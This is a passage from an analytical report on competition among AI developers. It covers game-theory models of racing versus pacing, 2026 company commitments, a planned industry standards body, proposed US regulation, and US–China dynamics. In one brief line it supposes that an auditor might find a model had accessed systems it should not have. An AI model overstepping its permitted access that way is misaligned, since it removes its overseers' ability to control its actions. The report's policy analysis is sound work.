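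The model leaves out most of what advocates of pacing hope for, because its teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other or make agreements.

### Whether profit alone can make companies slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can continuously adjust how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

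If that risk is low, the companies race. If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the assurance game. If it is high, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research also favours pacing, because companies then give up less by keeping to the safe limit.

The catch is how high the risk has to be. Let G be the yearly growth of profits when both companies race, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed. If the yearly risk of disaster while racing is constant, two equally advanced companies earn more by pacing together than by racing together only if that risk exceeds

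(1 − g) × G.

If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, the threshold is 5% a year. Jones calculated that society should accept a yearly extinction risk of at most about 1.7% for an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year. The growth rates measure different things, but the comparison suggests why profit is a poor substitute for public policy. A company in this model loses only its profits in a disaster that may kill everyone else.

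Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their best models until release, because a company that cheats can then build a bigger lead before anyone responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found information dangerous. The results differ because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react to what they learn. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful when there is a way to respond to a company that speeds up.

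Quick detection can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a company that stops can never restart, it may tempt each company to let the other stop first. If trust is low enough, the companies race until a disaster happens.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can either race to superintelligence or stop. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states fear losing control of AI enough, a moratorium serves their own interests. If they fear it somewhat less, they will stop only if they trust each other. In another case, the leading state stops and the one behind races, hoping to overtake it. States that are nearly level are most tempted to race. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

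*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that competitors race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. This can happen if each expects the other to race anyway and thinks its own restraint would barely lower the danger. The models differ partly in how much one participant can reduce the risk by holding back. One company's restraint halves the risk in the two-company example, but would reduce it much less in a race with ten equally dangerous participants.

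### How company promises have held up

Events in 2026 support both views. In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It has since delayed a training run, so the withdrawal didn't rule out restraint. But a promise also helps competitors predict what a company will do, and in an assurance game a company that is less sure of its rival's restraint has more reason to race.

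OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes an exception for when a competitor has weaker safeguards. Rodriguez paraphrases it as saying that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well. The actual clause is stricter, because OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and must share information to show that its own safeguards remain better. Still, being better than a competitor can be a low standard. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a careless company at 40, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 41. Beyond that, the main limit is OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

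Competitors kept releasing models in the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The companies that were pacing their work also kept releasing models. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI say they mean to moderate their work rather than stop it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

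These releases show that one company's delay did not lead the others to hold back their products. They do not establish that anyone took advantage of a pause, because OpenAI had resumed training by 1 October and models released in October or November came from work that began much earlier. According to Anews, OpenAI now cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards.

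### Evaluators and a standards body

The companies have made some progress on verification. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed. Amodei sees this as an example of a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract talented staff and other companies then copy them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. This can work for practices that employees like and that don't slow a company much. It is less likely to work for a long delay, because the company would lose its lead and its competitors would have a reason not to follow.

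The commitment has also weakened in practice. thezvi reports that the companies give evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. If evaluators cannot see how a company trains its next model, they cannot assure its competitors that it is holding back.

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, and *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reports that they are now going ahead without the government.

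Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. An AI body without such backing could publish standards and check whether its members follow them, but a company that disliked the results could leave. The body would provide some of the verification in the two-company example but hardly any of the penalties.

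### What legislation could change

Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough. In a passage quoted by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he writes that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. His five principles would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
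- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use after a well-defined procedure.
- Every company admits embedded evaluators.
- Every company observes the waiting period of 60 to 90 days.
- The authorities can stop the training or use of models that reach a given capability without matching safety and security. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes this last principle in the most detail.

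Together these would provide both verification and penalties, and they would apply to every American competitor at once. A company that wanted to be careful would no longer have to trust the others to be careful too.

thezvi doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a company like Meta or xAI could not satisfy on paper. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. thezvi notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety document to comply with the law and keeps another for its actual policy.

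Lotz (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that U.S. states have so far led AI regulation in the country. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. He also thinks companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Both policies would limit the damage if Congress passed a weak law.

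Congress may not pass an AI law soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it and that enough Republicans are unlikely to vote to override. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction.

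The White House has preferred a voluntary agreement. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they later set deadlines for each company to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January deadline.

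The accord has no legal force, but it is more useful than that suggests because it includes companies that are not planning the standards body. An auditor could discover that a model had accessed systems it should not have. But these milestones do not limit how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could meet all of them while racing.

Another voluntary agreement, the Paris call for AI safety and security, commits companies to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries and ten companies among its supporters, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, so the agreement does little to reassure a company or country that worries mainly about one of those four.

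### The dispute over China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The same objection applies to pacing, and his answer is to slow China down as well. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protect model weights and research secrets, and crack down on distillation.

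The AI Futures Project doubts that this would gain enough time, because the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary. He therefore wants to pause and negotiate first, and he thinks an early pause would also show China that the United States is serious.

A simple calculation shows what each side depends on. Suppose the United States leads by nine months, the middle of Amodei's range, and slows to half speed.

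| Chinese speed, compared with today | When China catches up | Extra time gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | After 18 months | 9 months |
| Three-quarters | After 36 months | 18 months |
| Half | Never | No limit |

If China doesn't slow down, the slowdown gains less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Gaining that much would require measures that also slow China. China would slow somewhat even without new controls, since its developers would have less to copy and, as Lifland and colleagues add, less to steal. But if alignment takes many years, even the time gained in the second row is far too little, and only an agreement or very effective controls would be enough.

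thezvi thinks the United States has a bigger advantage than Amodei allows, especially if the worry is that China would catch up and then push the frontier much further by itself. If he is right, a slowdown could last longer than the table suggests without giving China a decisive lead.

Lifland's plan is also risky because a pause can persuade a rival that prefers mutual restraint to hold back too, but it rewards one that is waiting for a chance to overtake. The risk therefore depends largely on how seriously China's leaders take the danger of losing control of AI. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of this is growing worldwide, but the US polls they cite are weak evidence of opinion in Beijing.

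*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for racing as a way to serve a country's interests faces severe challenges, even if one grants many of the assumptions of those who favour it. This weakens the claim that any pause must hand victory to China, since a country gains little by being first to build a system nobody can control. But that point gives no reason for restraint to a government that expects to keep control.

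Export controls have mixed effects too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger gap between competitors lowers the risk, because the leader can take precautions and still stay ahead, while more enmity between them raises it. Controls may widen the gap but also increase the enmity, which would make the agreement that Lifland wants harder to negotiate.

In September the two governments took a first step towards talking by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. Amodei welcomes the hotline. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but it does not let either country check whether the other is slowing down. That would require the kind of chip monitoring that advocates of a halt propose.

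### Does regulation protect the leading companies?

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation because it would keep competitors out. Le Pogam, who founded an AI start-up, argues that when regulation is made for companies with large legal teams, those companies get to write the rules and "close the club" behind them.

This concern is reasonable, because much of the expense of audits and risk reports is the same whatever a company's size. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but 10% for one earning $500 million. Some of Amodei's measures against China would also help Anthropic commercially. For example, a crackdown on distillation would protect it from cheaper models that imitate Claude.

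Other parts of his proposal do not fit the charge well. The rules would exempt companies far from the frontier. A waiting period for much more capable models mainly slows whoever is ahead, which gives smaller companies time to catch up. A company that wanted the law to protect it would be unlikely to ask to stay liable after complying with it.

The planned standards body is more open to the charge than legislation is. Three competitors would set the standards for their industry without government oversight. If they also agreed to slow down, the agreement could resemble a cartel that restricts supply, so Amodei wants governments to help where competition law is an obstacle. A public agency could set the same limits openly, and smaller companies could challenge them in court.

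In most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues model, a race between fewer teams is less dangerous, and two companies can watch each other more easily than 20 can. Regulation that keeps newcomers out might therefore make restraint more stable while raising prices and concentrating power in a few companies. Someone who accepts rules for the sake of safety still has reason to oppose those that exclude competitors without making AI safer.
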